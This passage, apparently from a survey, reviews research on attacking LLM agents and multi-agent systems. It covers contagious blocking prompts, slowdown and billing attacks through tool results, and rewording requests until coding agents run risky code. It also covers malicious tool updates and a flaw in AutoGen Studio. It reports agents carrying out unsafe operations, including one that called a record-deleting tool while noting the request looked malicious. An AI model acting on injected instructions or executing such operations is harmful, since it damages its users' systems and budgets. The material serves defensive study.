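aᵗ(P) = R for all t ≥ t₀

The attack sustains itself because R works as a new copy of P. If every agent complies, the attack eventually blocks every agent that messages from the first one can reach. Real models do not always comply, so the experiments measured the share of agents that ended up blocked.

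The researchers built groups in AutoGen and Camel, another open-source framework, and let the agents talk freely. They ran ten trials of each setup and chose the first victim at random. For comparison, they used an attack from *Breaking Agents* that directly orders an agent to repeat its last action and to ask others to do the same.

In the first experiment, every agent could see every message. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged over the four models and both frameworks, CORBA blocked 80% of the agents in groups of three, 72% in groups of five and 61% in groups of ten. The older attack blocked 83%, 74% and 47%. CORBA's average was higher only in groups of ten, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the older attack. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the older attack did better at every group size.

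CORBA had a much clearer advantage when each agent could talk only to certain others. The next table shows the results averaged over the four models.

| Arrangement of agents | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the older attack | Turns until CORBA peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 83% | 44% | 6.0 |
| Cycle | 91% | 52% | 4.9 |
| Tree | 80% | 45% | 5.8 |
| Star | 95% | 75% | 4.0 |
| Random | 72% | 42% | 6.1 |

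Spread was fastest in the star, presumably because its central agent is one step from all the others. The older attack reached its peak on the first turn in every arrangement and then stopped spreading. The percentages suggest that each group had six agents. In a chain of six, an attack that blocked only the first victim and its direct neighbours would reach 44% of the agents on average, which matches the older attack's result. But the same calculation also gives 44% for a star, so it doesn't explain the 75% there.

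The speeds from the first experiment are harder to interpret. CORBA peaked after an average of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 turns in groups of three, five and ten agents. These averages were identical for all four models and both frameworks, even in a set-up where CORBA blocked only 22% of the agents, so they may depend more on the order in which the agents spoke than on how readily a model complied. In a further test with six agents in free conversation, CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

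The experiments show that blocking can spread through a group, but not how much useful work would be lost, because the agents had no task to finish. The paper measures the share of blocked agents and the number of turns until blocking peaks, but not tokens or money, so its claim that CORBA wastes computing resources is inferred from how the attack works. The groups also had no orchestrator like Magentic-One's, which makes every agent clear its working context when the team stalls and might therefore break the loop. A monitor that looked for violent or otherwise harmful content intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks, since repetitive conversation is not harmful in that sense.

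### Correct answers that arrive late

A blocked agent is easy to notice because it never delivers anything. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agent finishes its task correctly but takes about ten times as long.

Hostile text in an instruction or a tool result leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a hard reasoning problem, which the agent tries to solve before it resumes the user's task. The page also contains text that stays in the agent's history and makes the agent reason at length in later steps. The agent is vulnerable because it trusts whatever its tools return.

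The researchers tested single agents that shopped online, handled email or worked with an operating system. The table gives the average time per task without and with the attack, in runs where the agent had opened the page.

| Model | Shopping | Email | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s → 170 s | 17 s → 182 s | 20 s → 200 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s → 325 s | 30 s → 335 s | 38 s → 360 s |
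| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s → 310 s | 28 s → 320 s | 34 s → 345 s |

The slowdown ranged from 9.4-fold to 11.4-fold. Accuracy was between 91% and 96% without the attack, and the attack never changed it by more than two percentage points. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the time rose about tenfold while the reasoning text grew only five- or sixfold, so a monitor that counted only that text would have underestimated the delay.

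Li and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the agent gets the task wrong, because errors often make a system stop early and so save resources. But all nine average times under attack are longer than two minutes, so if typical runs are close to the average, most of these correct answers would arrive too late for a user with a two-minute deadline.

The attack works only if the agent opens the page. Hostile text in the agent's surroundings got it to do so in 91% to 95% of attempts on the two open models, where the researchers could use the models' internal calculations to refine the text. The rate was 44% to 58% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they could reach only through its public interface. The higher figures are somewhat uncertain. The main results give 93% to 95% for the shopping agent on Llama, but two later comparisons give 74% and 82% for what appears to be the same set-up.

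Preparing the attack also costs money. Finding a text that made the GPT-3.5-Turbo shopping agent open the page cost about $10 in model calls, and refining the page took another 900 trial runs. The result was a delay of two and a half minutes on one purchase, so the attack makes economic sense only if the same text works on many runs or if one delay is very costly to the victim.

Li and colleagues discuss spending limits, filters for irrelevant content and monitoring as possible protections, but they did not test them. They expect that any spending limit low enough to stop the attack would also interrupt some legitimate but difficult tasks.

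Attackers can also target the model service that the agents depend on. *ThinkTrap* (2026), presented at NDSS, a network security conference, describes a search for single prompts that make a model generate text almost without end. According to the presentation, such prompts can reduce a service's throughput to nearly zero or even crash its servers, and limiting the number of requests is not enough to prevent this. The researchers tested the effect on throughput with a model they hosted themselves. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues consider it unlikely that attacks on a rented model would make an agent unavailable to its other users, because large commercial providers isolate their customers from one another. The danger is greater for an organisation that runs all its agents on one small server of its own.

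### Costs that recur after the injection

Providers usually charge for every token a model reads. In a long task, each call typically includes the earlier conversation, so the provider can charge again at steps three, four and five for a tool result the agent received at step two. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this repetition. The attacker controls the results returned by a remote tool that the user has already approved, but cannot change the user's task, the host application or its settings. The results have the right format and look relevant, but contain unnecessary material and encourage the agent to ask for more.

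If the initial prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens and the agent calls the model N times, the total input is

N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

If P and T are both 1,000, 10 calls use 55,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 210,000, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the input. This growth also happens in harmless work, but an attacker can make it worse by lengthening the results or keeping the agent busy for more steps.

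Zhang and colleagues first checked the mechanism in eight sessions of a document search, using a model identified as GPT-5.5. In one session, they added 400 tokens of padding to the tool's first result only. The next three model calls each read 404 to 407 more tokens than the same calls in a harmless session, although the tool was returning normal results again. When every result contained padding, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. It disappeared when the host application removed the padding before the next call. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions. Two sessions had unreliable token counts, so each comparison is based on only one or two runs. A larger sample would probably show the same pattern, because it follows directly from how the host builds each prompt.

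The main experiment covered 243 runs on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times as large as the input to the first call. Because this ratio compares a session with its own first call, it does not show how much the attack raised the cost of the task. A better comparison is the cost at list prices, which averaged $0.82 (maximum $3.40) for 69 attacked sessions and about $0.014 (maximum $0.025) for nine harmless ones. The harmless sessions involved a different task, which may account for part of the gap.

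A separate comparison fixed the session length at four turns. Two types of attack then raised the cost by 19% to 31%, and a third, which began with small results, left it unchanged or slightly lower. The much larger increase in the main experiment therefore probably came mostly from extra turns. Across models and attacks, input growth correlated strongly with the number of turns (0.79). On Llama 3.3, the simplest attack always ended within two turns and did comparatively little damage.

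The host application can reduce the cost by keeping less of the history, but the agent may need what the application discards. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the full history, with earlier tool results deleted, and with those results replaced by short factual summaries. On tasks where the tool kept adding material, the full history cost 21% to 36% more than either alternative. On tasks that required earlier results, agents working from summaries succeeded 10 times out of 12 with one provider and 11 times out of 12 with the other. With the results deleted, they succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each provider.

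The researchers also tested limits on prompt size, prompt growth, the number of tool calls and total cost, all of which the host checks before each model call. These limits would have stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In live tests they stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. But the cap on consecutive tool calls also interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of eight to 12 steps. When the researchers enforced that cap only if the history was growing abnormally, it interrupted none of them, although the cost limit still stopped seven. If a limit is too strict, an attacker can stop the work just by using up the allowance.

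Few tool developers have built in such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that provide MCP servers or connections. Seventeen had some safeguard of this kind, and only one project limited cost. When the researchers reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's official Python toolkit, the maintainers closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for what it feeds back to the model. That matches how the protocol divides responsibility, but a user whose host application also lacks limits has no protection.

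Other studies report very different multipliers. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues used chains of tool calls to raise output by up to 658 times. *Overthinking Loops* (2026) reports that tools that send an agent into loops can make it use up to 142 times as many tokens. *Clawdrain* reports a six- to sevenfold increase in a realistic OpenClaw installation, and about ninefold when the attack went wrong in a way that used even more resources. The first two figures are maximums and the studies measure different things, so the figures cannot be used to rank the attacks. But they suggest that the damage in a realistic installation can be much smaller than the worst case in a benchmark.

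An attacker may also want to use the victim's computing power, not just waste it. In *LeechHijack* (2025), as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a malicious MCP tool answers legitimate requests but slips extra work into its results, which the agent then does at the victim's expense. The study checked whether the agent still completed the original task accurately, which would help the attack go unnoticed.

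### Full memory and full disks

The attacks described so far waste the model's computation. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luo and colleagues looked instead at the memory and disk space of the software around the model. They examined 20 popular open-source agent applications and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them, including one in AutoGen and six in AgentScope, another framework for building multi-agent systems.

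The flaws differ in how long the application keeps the data it stores. Some data disappear after a single exchange, so an attacker has to exhaust the memory with one request. Other data remain until the conversation ends and can accumulate over many turns. Data that the application never deletes can accumulate across conversations. Luo and colleagues identified 2,025 places in the 20 applications where stored data might become a problem. About 77% of these places released the data after one exchange, 14% at the end of the conversation and 9% never.

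One application could download papers for a literature review. It limited each download to 30 seconds and each conversation to about ten turns, but it kept the files after a conversation ended and did not limit their total size. A user could therefore fill the disk through a series of conversations that each stayed within the limits.

To find such flaws, the researchers' tool, AgentDoS, traced where each application stored data. It then had GPT-4.1 write requests in ordinary language and revise them according to how much memory or disk space they used. The tool reported a flaw only if the application stopped responding, and manual checks confirmed all 36. A larger server would take longer to fill than those in the tests, which had the minimum hardware each application required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if the developers had not specified a minimum.

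Luo and colleagues estimate that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the flaws, which is probably too high. They checked a random 5% of the places the tool had not flagged and found two real flaws among 103. At that rate, the unflagged places would contain about 39 more, roughly as many as the tool found. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could be much lower or higher.

A shared application also lets an attacker shift the blame to another user. The attacker uses up most of the available space and stops just short of the limit. The next person to make a normal request then triggers the failure and appears to the maintainers to have caused it. This harms people who never encountered any hostile material.

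Developers told the researchers they keep so much data because they cannot predict what an agent will need later. AutoGPT's developers responded to one of the flaws by limiting each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and by deleting the directory when the task ends. Such limits work, but a literature review that needs more than 1 GB of papers would fail.

### How far the results apply to injected code

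None of these attackers planted a program for the system to run. The table lists what they supplied instead.

| Study | What the attacker supplied | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, CORBA | A message to one agent | Groups of three to ten agents in conversation |
| Li and colleagues, OTora | Text in instructions, tool results and a web page | Single agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text returned by an approved tool | Single agents |
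| Luo and colleagues | Ordinary-looking requests from a user | Complete applications, tested from outside |
| *ThinkTrap* | A user's prompt | Model services |
| *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* | Altered training data | A retrained model and single agents |

Injected code could also exhaust a system, but it would not depend on a model in the same way. Hostile text works only while a model keeps responding to it, whereas a program can occupy the processor or fill the disk without further model output. A monitor that counts tokens might therefore miss a runaway program. A sandbox that limits processing time and memory could stop the program, but it would not stop two agents trapped in a pointless conversation. Because of these differences, the success rates of the text attacks cannot serve as estimates for injected code.

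The findings about shared resources apply better to injected code. The work of Luo and colleagues is the most relevant, because an injected program can fill a disk that has no limit on total storage, just as a user's requests can. The billing mechanism should also apply, because a program's output enters an agent's history like any other tool result. CORBA is the least relevant, because its spread depends on each agent responding to a message.

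In the Bowers experiment, planted program code did multiply the team's model calls, but the researchers had not designed it to consume resources.

Evidence on whole multi-agent systems is thin even for text attacks. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call the evidence on shared resources sparse and name CORBA as the only direct demonstration. They count an attack in this category only if it makes the system less available to other agents, so slowing one agent or making its run more expensive does not qualify. By that standard, the tenfold delays in OTora and the recurring charges measured by Zhang and colleagues show only what can happen to one member of a team. Those experiments left out the retries, handoffs and shared services that determine how much of the delay or cost would reach the other members.

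## Benchmarks that compare models and designs

A benchmark runs the same cases on many systems and applies the same test of success to each. The experiments described so far show that an attack worked on the systems chosen for them. With fixed cases, researchers can change the model, the arrangement of agents or the surrounding software and see which change alters the result. Benchmarks often sacrifice realism because thousands of cases have to run identically and at low cost. Most benchmarks for multi-agent systems therefore use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tools, and the attacker's code never runs. Readers can compare success rates within one benchmark but not between benchmarks.

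### Benchmarks with simulated tools

Kavathekar and colleagues built TAMAS around five settings (education, law, finance, healthcare and news), each with a team of four agents. It has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks, which use 211 tools. Two of its six attack types alter the user's request, one plants instructions in a tool's output, and three use compromised agents that talk nonsense, collude or contradict each other. The tools are short functions that only return a sentence, so a tool for deleting records returns a message that they were deleted but deletes nothing. TAMAS therefore tests whether agents choose harmful actions, without running malicious code.

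The benchmark sorts each attacked run into one of four outcomes and combines their shares:

safety = A₁ + 0.5 × A₂ − 0.5 × A₃ − A₄

A₁ is the share of immediate refusals, A₂ of refusals after the work has begun, A₃ of attacks that failed without a refusal, and A₄ of successful attacks. The researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the attack types. They then combine it with P, the share of the necessary tools that the system calls on harmless tasks:

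Effective Robustness Score = 2 × safety × P ÷ (safety + P)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. The safety formula rewards refusal more than resistance, so a system that ignored every planted instruction and continued its task would score −50 on the original scale of −100 to 100, before rescaling.

The ranking of the ten models depends heavily on the framework:

| Arrangement | Highest score | Second | Llama-3.1-8B |
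|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | GPT-4o-mini, 53.4 | GPT-4o, 50.0 | 28.9 |
| AutoGen, fixed order | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 47.3 | GPT-4o-mini, 35.6 | 22.3 |
| AutoGen, agents choose who is next | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 42.5 | 20.5 |
| CrewAI, central manager | Llama-3.1-8B, 66.1 | GPT-4o, 54.6 | 66.1 |
| CrewAI, fixed order | Llama-3.1-8B, 80.7 | GPT-4o, 52.1 | 80.7 |

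Llama-3.1-8B came last in one arrangement and first in two others, largely because it refused far more often in CrewAI. The score therefore depends on the framework as well as the model.

In TAMAS, the arrangement of agents greatly affected how often planted instructions in tool outputs succeeded. They succeeded in 27% of cases with Magentic-One's orchestrator, 56% with a fixed order and 52% when the agents chose who went next. With GPT-4o, they succeeded in 4 of 50 cases against the orchestrated team and 25 of 50 against the fixed-order team. The orchestrated team also did more of the harmless work. But these planted instructions were blunt orders to abandon the task, a kind that almost never worked in the Cornell experiments. TAMAS contains nothing like the false status reports that hijacked orchestrators in those experiments.

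ACIARENA, by An and colleagues, pairs ordinary problems, including programming tasks, with 28 attacks to make 1,356 cases. The attacker may alter what an agent reads, its job description or the messages between agents, and may aim to hijack the system, disrupt its work or extract secrets. A string search or a judging model checks the system's final response to decide whether the attack succeeded. A malicious program counts as a success if it appears in that response, and the test does not run it.

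Programming was by far the most vulnerable task. With GPT-4o-mini, hijacking succeeded on code in 100% of cases against MetaGPT and a debating team, 95% against a system that samples several answers, 81% against AutoGen, 48% against AgentVerse and 20% against CAMEL. On mathematics, the success rate was no higher than 28% against any system. An and colleagues suggest that malicious content is easier to hide in long, structured programs and that small changes to these programs have large effects.

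CAMEL solved only 14% of the programming problems without an attack, which makes its low rate less impressive. AgentVerse solved 58%, the most of any system, and still solved 41% under hijacking. The researchers credit its critic, an agent that comments on the others' work, but their experiment cannot isolate the critic's effect because the six systems differ in many other ways. In a separate test, they kept the connections between agents fixed and changed only the agents' roles, and the CORBA blocking attack went from nearly always succeeding to being largely ineffective. The earlier results for chains and stars may therefore depend on what their agents were told to do.

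An and colleagues also tried existing defences on the programming tasks. The table gives the hijacking success rate in three systems, and its last column gives MetaGPT's clean task success.

| Defence | AutoGen | AgentVerse | MetaGPT | MetaGPT, clean task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 50% | 79% | 58% |
| Trained detector | 96% | 53% | 91% | 26% |
| Markers around outside text | 96% | 50% | 67% | 19% |
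| Repeating the user's task | 80% | 33% | 10% | 51% |
| AGrail, a checking agent | 36% | 40% | 12% | 7% |
| G-Safeguard, which prunes connections | 67% | 33% | 46% | 31% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 8% | 12% | 0% | 44% |

AGrail stopped most attacks on MetaGPT but also blocked nearly all of its useful work. Repeating the user's task helped against hijacking but made secret extraction more successful in AutoGen and MetaGPT, where the attacker's aim was part of the legitimate task. ACI-Sentinel, the researchers' own method, keeps only the information the task needs after each step. It did best in this comparison, but disruption attacks still succeeded in 83% of cases in AutoGen, and their success rate in AgentVerse rose from 60% to 74%.

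### Planner and executor

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest division of labour, in which a planner breaks up the task and an executor calls the tools. It has 84 ordinary tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and 120 malicious goals. The tools are again simulated, and none of the cases runs an attacker's program.

The planner mattered more than the executor for both performance and security. With a weak model as planner, task success could fall to about 30%, and a better executor did not make up for it. Removing the planner's memory of earlier steps also reduced performance substantially, while the executor performed almost as well without memory. With OpenAI's models, harmful instructions succeeded in 82% of cases when inserted before the planner started, compared with 61% when inserted just before the executor started. With Google's models the two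 rates were much closer, at 89% and 85%.

Dong and colleagues conclude that better performance comes with lower robustness, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows bad ones. The evidence is thin. They compared only three pairs of models from each company. Their main example compares a pair with about 72% task success and 82.5% attack success to another pair with 70% and 81%, but these differences are within the margins of error. In a further test that allowed more rounds of work, the OpenAI pair that was most vulnerable to harmful requests (85%) had the lowest task success of the three.

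ACIARENA supports a narrower version of the claim, because a system that can do very little, such as CAMEL, has few ways to cause harm. It also found that stronger models were more vulnerable to disruption.

### When the code really runs

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested code interpreters, which are single agents that write a program, run it, read the output and try again. Each agent ran in a Docker container with real files and processes. After every case, a probe checked whether a file had changed or a process had started. If the harm had occurred, the attack counted as successful even if the agent refused in its reply.

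The benchmark tests both the model and the runtime, the software that executes the model's code. OpenInterpreter passes the code straight to the terminal, while OpenCodeInterpreter isolates the code, scans it for forbidden operations and cleans its output. The researchers ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on both, with 750 cases for each type of attack.

| Attack | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
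| False conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Malicious tool output or program | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Malicious request | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Hidden trigger in the system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

The stricter runtime reduced one kind of attack by 20 points but lowered the average by only three. The second row compares two attacks. In OpenInterpreter, the malicious material arrived as a tool's output, and the model had to read it and write the program itself. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's program with a malicious one just before it ran. Replacing the program is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to injected code in the strict sense, and the runtime's checks failed to prevent the harm in most cases.

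Changing the model had a larger effect. On OpenInterpreter, attacks succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-4o and 48% with GPT-5-mini, which refused more often.

### Refusing and executing

Many safety tests count refusals. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) examines how well refusals predict what an agent does. The agents ran real code in fresh Docker containers, and the researchers used logs and file changes to determine the outcome. Some cases supplied risky code to run, and others described the operation in words. The researchers first made each request directly, then presented it as routine engineering work and revised the wording if the attempt failed.

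The following averages come from the paper's results for 12 combinations of a model and an open framework.

| Request | Refused | Neither refused nor succeeded | Unsafe operation carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, asked directly | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Code, after rewording and revision | 4% | 23% | 74% |
| Description, asked directly | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| Description, after rewording and revision | 10% | 37% | 53% |

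The paper's detailed results show that the 44% and 28% are rates of unsafe execution under direct requests. Its text, however, describes them as refusal rates and compares them with the later execution rates of 74% and 53% to measure a "language-execution security gap". The difference of 25 to 30 points is actually a rise in unsafe execution, and a comparison with refusals has to use the first column.

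Even read that way, refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a model carries out risky requests. One small model on OpenCodeInterpreter refused 32% of direct requests to run risky code and carried out only 6%, because it failed at most of the rest. GPT-5.1 in another framework refused 12% and carried out 84%. A model with a low refusal rate may therefore be failing at the requests or carrying them out, and the only way to tell is to check the state of the machine.

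Most of the later increase seems to have come from repeated attempts. For GPT-4o in one framework, rewording alone cut refusals from 38% to 8% but raised unsafe execution only from 60.4% to 61.1%. With up to two rounds of revision and four variants in each, unsafe execution reached 93.7%. Other attack methods given the same number of attempts gained less, so repetition was not the only cause.

Commercial products did no better. When asked directly to run risky code, OpenAI's Codex did so in 80% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, in 70%. The full procedure raised these rates to 97% and 92%. Both this study and CIBER take their cases from RedCode, an earlier collection of risky operations, some of which are mild. One of CIBER's examples only lists the files in a directory, which many users have good reason to do. The requests also come from the user, so the figures do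 not measure how often code planted by an outsider would run.

Agents can also recognise harm without refusing. In one TAMAS run, an agent remarked that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, then called the tool that deletes them.

### Attacks on availability

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that use Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different developers find one another and exchange tasks. Two of its six attacks target availability. One opens many tasks that wait for further input and never supplies it, so each task keeps occupying a slot. The other makes agents pass work in a circle.

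Both attacks succeeded in every trial on the protocol's official demonstration software, adapted for travel, healthcare and finance. The software really did stall and loop, though no injected program caused this. That result is unsurprising if the software sets no limit on waiting tasks or repeated handoffs, and demonstration software may not resemble a maintained product. A third attack, which returns a document containing a script, also succeeded in every trial, but the test counted a success whenever a marked document reached the client, whether or not a browser ran the script.

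Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to measure how much a team's performance drops on harmless tasks. When they placed one agent with undeclared functions in an otherwise honest team, the team's score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

PEAR's resource attacks are cruder. The user asks for something excessive, such as an enormous number of calendar entries, and the attack succeeds if the system reaches its time or retry limit. These attacks succeeded every time with OpenAI's models and in 73% to 92% of cases with Google's. A long but legitimate job could reach the same limits.

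### Does adding agents make a system safer?

Only one of these seven benchmarks tests a single agent and teams on the same cases. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) adapted three single-agent tests and compared 13 designs. The table shows its results for GPT-4o on harmful and harmless tasks.

| Design | Browser, harmful completed | Browser, harmless completed | Code, harmful completed | Code, harmless completed |
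|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 93% | 9% | 58% |
| Orchestrator and one executor (three versions) | 3–5% | 83–93% | 14–25% | 56–70% |
| Orchestrator and two to four specialists | 27–38% | 95–98% | 18–26% | 38–48% |

Teams of specialists were clearly less safe in the browser. On code, every team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, although the smallest increase, from 15 to 23 of 160 cases, could be due to chance. The apparent benefit of a single executor in the browser, between five and seven cases in 100, could also be due to chance. The third test, of desktop use, provides little evidence because the systems completed almost none of the harmless tasks.

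The stage at which agents refused helps explain the results for code. The single agent refused 84% of the harmful requests while planning, whereas the teams of specialists refused only 14% to 26%. The specialists refused another 32% to 39% during the work, which did not make up the difference. They were also worse at harmless programming.

These results concern a malicious user. Hagag and colleagues gave the agents working tools in a sandbox and used a model to judge whether the agents had completed the harmful task. But injected code usually arrives after the system has accepted an honest request, when a refusal at the planning stage can no longer help.

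Adding agents is more likely to make a system safer if a new agent examines the whole result and can stop it. The reviewer in the Bowers experiment caught most planted functions this way, and AgentVerse's critic may have done something similar. The TAMAS results for planted instructions suggest that it also matters who directs the team. A team tends to be less safe if dividing the work hides its purpose, or if the added agents are themselves open to attack. PEAR shows that a compromised planner is particularly dangerous. In ACIARENA, guarding one role in a CAMEL team using GPT-4o would not have been enough, because the most dangerous member was the critic for hijacking, the agent that specifies the task for disruption, and the assistant for extracting secrets.

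Yang and colleagues also find that the same architecture can raise or lower risk, depending on the model, the agents' roles and what needs protection. Hagag and colleagues changed more than the number of agents in their comparison, since each specialist had fewer tools and narrower instructions.

For code that arrives from outside, the question is still open, as a comparison of the benchmarks' designs makes clear.

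| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Does harmful code run? | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues, TAMAS | Requests, tool outputs, agents | No, simulated tools | Teams |
| An and colleagues, ACIARENA | Agents' inputs, job descriptions, messages | Not tested, final response only | Teams |
| Dong and colleagues, PEAR | Requests, messages, system prompts | No, simulated tools | Teams |
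| Ba and colleagues, CIBER | Requests, tool outputs, memory, system prompts | Yes, in containers | Single agents |
| Ge and colleagues | Requests | Yes, in containers | Single agents |
| Li and colleagues, A2ASecBench | Requests, remote agents | Not tested, though stalls and loops are real | Teams |
| Hagag and colleagues | Requests | Agents can run code in a sandbox, but a model judges success | Both |

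None of these benchmarks compares a single agent with a team of agents when code planted in outside material can run. CIBER's containers and probes could support such a test if researchers added a matching team.

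## Flaws found by auditing agent frameworks and tools

An audit examines the software around the model, such as the code that starts tools, checks permissions and installs add-ons, whereas attack experiments and benchmarks measure how often an attack works. Auditors look for a path from something an outsider controls to something only the user should control. One working demonstration proves that such a path exists, but it doesn't show how many installations leave it open, how often an agent would follow it, or whether an attacker has ever used it.

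Most of the flaws described here can be exploited without a model making a bad decision, so a model that is better at refusing hostile instructions gives little protection against them. Ordinary software repairs can often fix them completely, which nobody has managed for prompt injection.

### AutoJack

AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's prototyping interface for AutoGen, lets developers assemble agents on screen and attach tools to them. Some of these tools are MCP servers that run on the developer's own machine. AutoGen Studio has to start those servers, so its development version included a control service that started programs on request. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed an attack it named AutoJack, in which a web page could reach this service if a browsing agent on the same machine opened the page. The attack was possible because three security assumptions failed.

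The service accepted only connections that identified themselves as coming from the same machine. This normally stops a hostile page that a person opens, because the browser reports which site the page came from. Microsoft says a browsing agent gets past this check because it already runs on the developer's machine, so whatever it loads counts as local. That explanation seems incomplete, since Microsoft also writes that a script's origin is whatever page the agent opened. Such an origin should have failed the check, but the demonstration still reached the service.

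The designers of AutoGen Studio exempted the MCP service from the shared login layer because they expected the service to check identity itself, but nobody wrote that check. Turning on any of the three sign-in options protected the rest of the application and left this service open.

The service was meant to start MCP servers, but it took the program's name from the request and had no list of permitted programs. A caller could therefore start any program the developer's account could run.

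Together, these gaps allowed the calculator demonstration described earlier. The model only had to open the page, which a page-summarising agent does for any address a user supplies. The attacker did not have to persuade an agent to write code, call an executor or misread a status report.

The maintainers changed the service so that it no longer reads the program's name from the connection request. A separate step now stores the name on the server under a random identifier, and the service refuses identifiers it does not recognise. The maintainers also routed requests to the MCP service through the normal login layer, but this does not protect a developer who runs AutoGen Studio with no sign-in option. Microsoft advises other developers to list the programs that a service of this kind may start, but its description of the repair does not mention such a list.

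### Did anyone install the vulnerable version?

Microsoft searched version 0.4.2.2, the stable release at the time. It concluded that no PyPI release had included the vulnerable service and that only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from source were exposed.

The Hacker News, a security news site, agrees that the stable release is safe. But it downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable service in both. The service started whatever program a request named, without checking who sent the request. The maintainers had not withdrawn either version, and PyPI did not yet offer a fixed one.

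The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a release. Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was never vulnerable. But anyone who installed one of the two pre-releases was exposed without building anything from source, so Microsoft's description of who was at risk is too narrow. Microsoft's own disclosure supports this. It describes the login exemption for the MCP service as part of "the version on PyPI", but Microsoft found no reference to that service in the stable release, so the exemption must come from another version.

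Neither account says how many people installed the pre-releases. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft reported no attacks on real users.

### When permission outlasts the code

AutoJack let an outsider start a program the developer had never approved. A tool that the user did approve can also become dangerous if its developer later changes the code and the agent still has permission to use it. Kan, Luo and colleagues call this the tool update gap in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (November 2026). They examine how agent software handles updates, then test the consequences experimentally.

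The attacker controls the release channel of a tool that the user installed when it was harmless. An update keeps the tool's name, description, input format and normal function but adds an unauthorised operation to its code. The operation runs inside the tool, so it never appears in the model's input. Some agents require the user to confirm each call, but the user can approve it without learning that the tool's code has changed.

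The researchers tested seven frameworks: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the main comparison, all seven ran on the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the user asked for a simple text clean-up. The malicious update to the tool also tried to send a file of fake credentials to a test receiver, place an order with a test service or overwrite a research note. For comparison, the researchers put the attack in the tool's description, as an instruction to the model to make an extra call. They also submitted each malicious version at first installation instead of as an update.

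| Where the attack was | When it arrived | Attack succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's code | Update | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Instruction to the model | Update | 20.2% | 96.4% |
| Tool's code | First installation | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to the model | First installation | 2.9% | 9.5% |

The rates in the bottom two rows are low because the researchers added a code review before installation, which kept out nearly all the malicious versions. The frameworks do not include this review by default. The researchers did not repeat the review for updates, so the contrast between the top and bottom rows partly results from the experiment's design. The comparison shows that a review at installation does not protect against code that arrives later.

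The attack succeeded in 2,098 of 2,100 tasks (99.9%). The attacker's code runs whenever the agent calls the tool correctly, so the experiment mostly measures how reliably agents call tools. In a later test with a tool that analysed tables, 33 badly formed calls made both the user's task and the attack fail. Across all their experiments, Kan and colleagues report attack success of 97.6% and task completion of 95.9%.

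The results of attacks through instructions depended heavily on the framework, even with the same model. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. The average of 20.2% leaves out some damage. Of 700 attempts to overwrite the research note, 101 inserted the attacker's text. Another 196 replaced the note with the wrong text but counted as failures.

Kan and colleagues then looked for a check that would stop malicious updates without blocking ordinary maintenance. When they accepted only updates that resembled the previous version, a threshold strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature. Loosening the threshold enough to admit all 40 meant blocking only one of the three attacks. A reviewing model rejected 98.3% of readable malicious updates, and a trial run in isolation exposed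 all 30 that the researchers tried, but both methods missed updates designed to conceal their behaviour.

The researchers conclude that permission should apply to the exact code someone examined and lapse when that code changes. This would close the gap they describe but require a new review for every update. It would not make the reviews more accurate, and a signature from the tool's usual developer would not help if that developer were the attacker.

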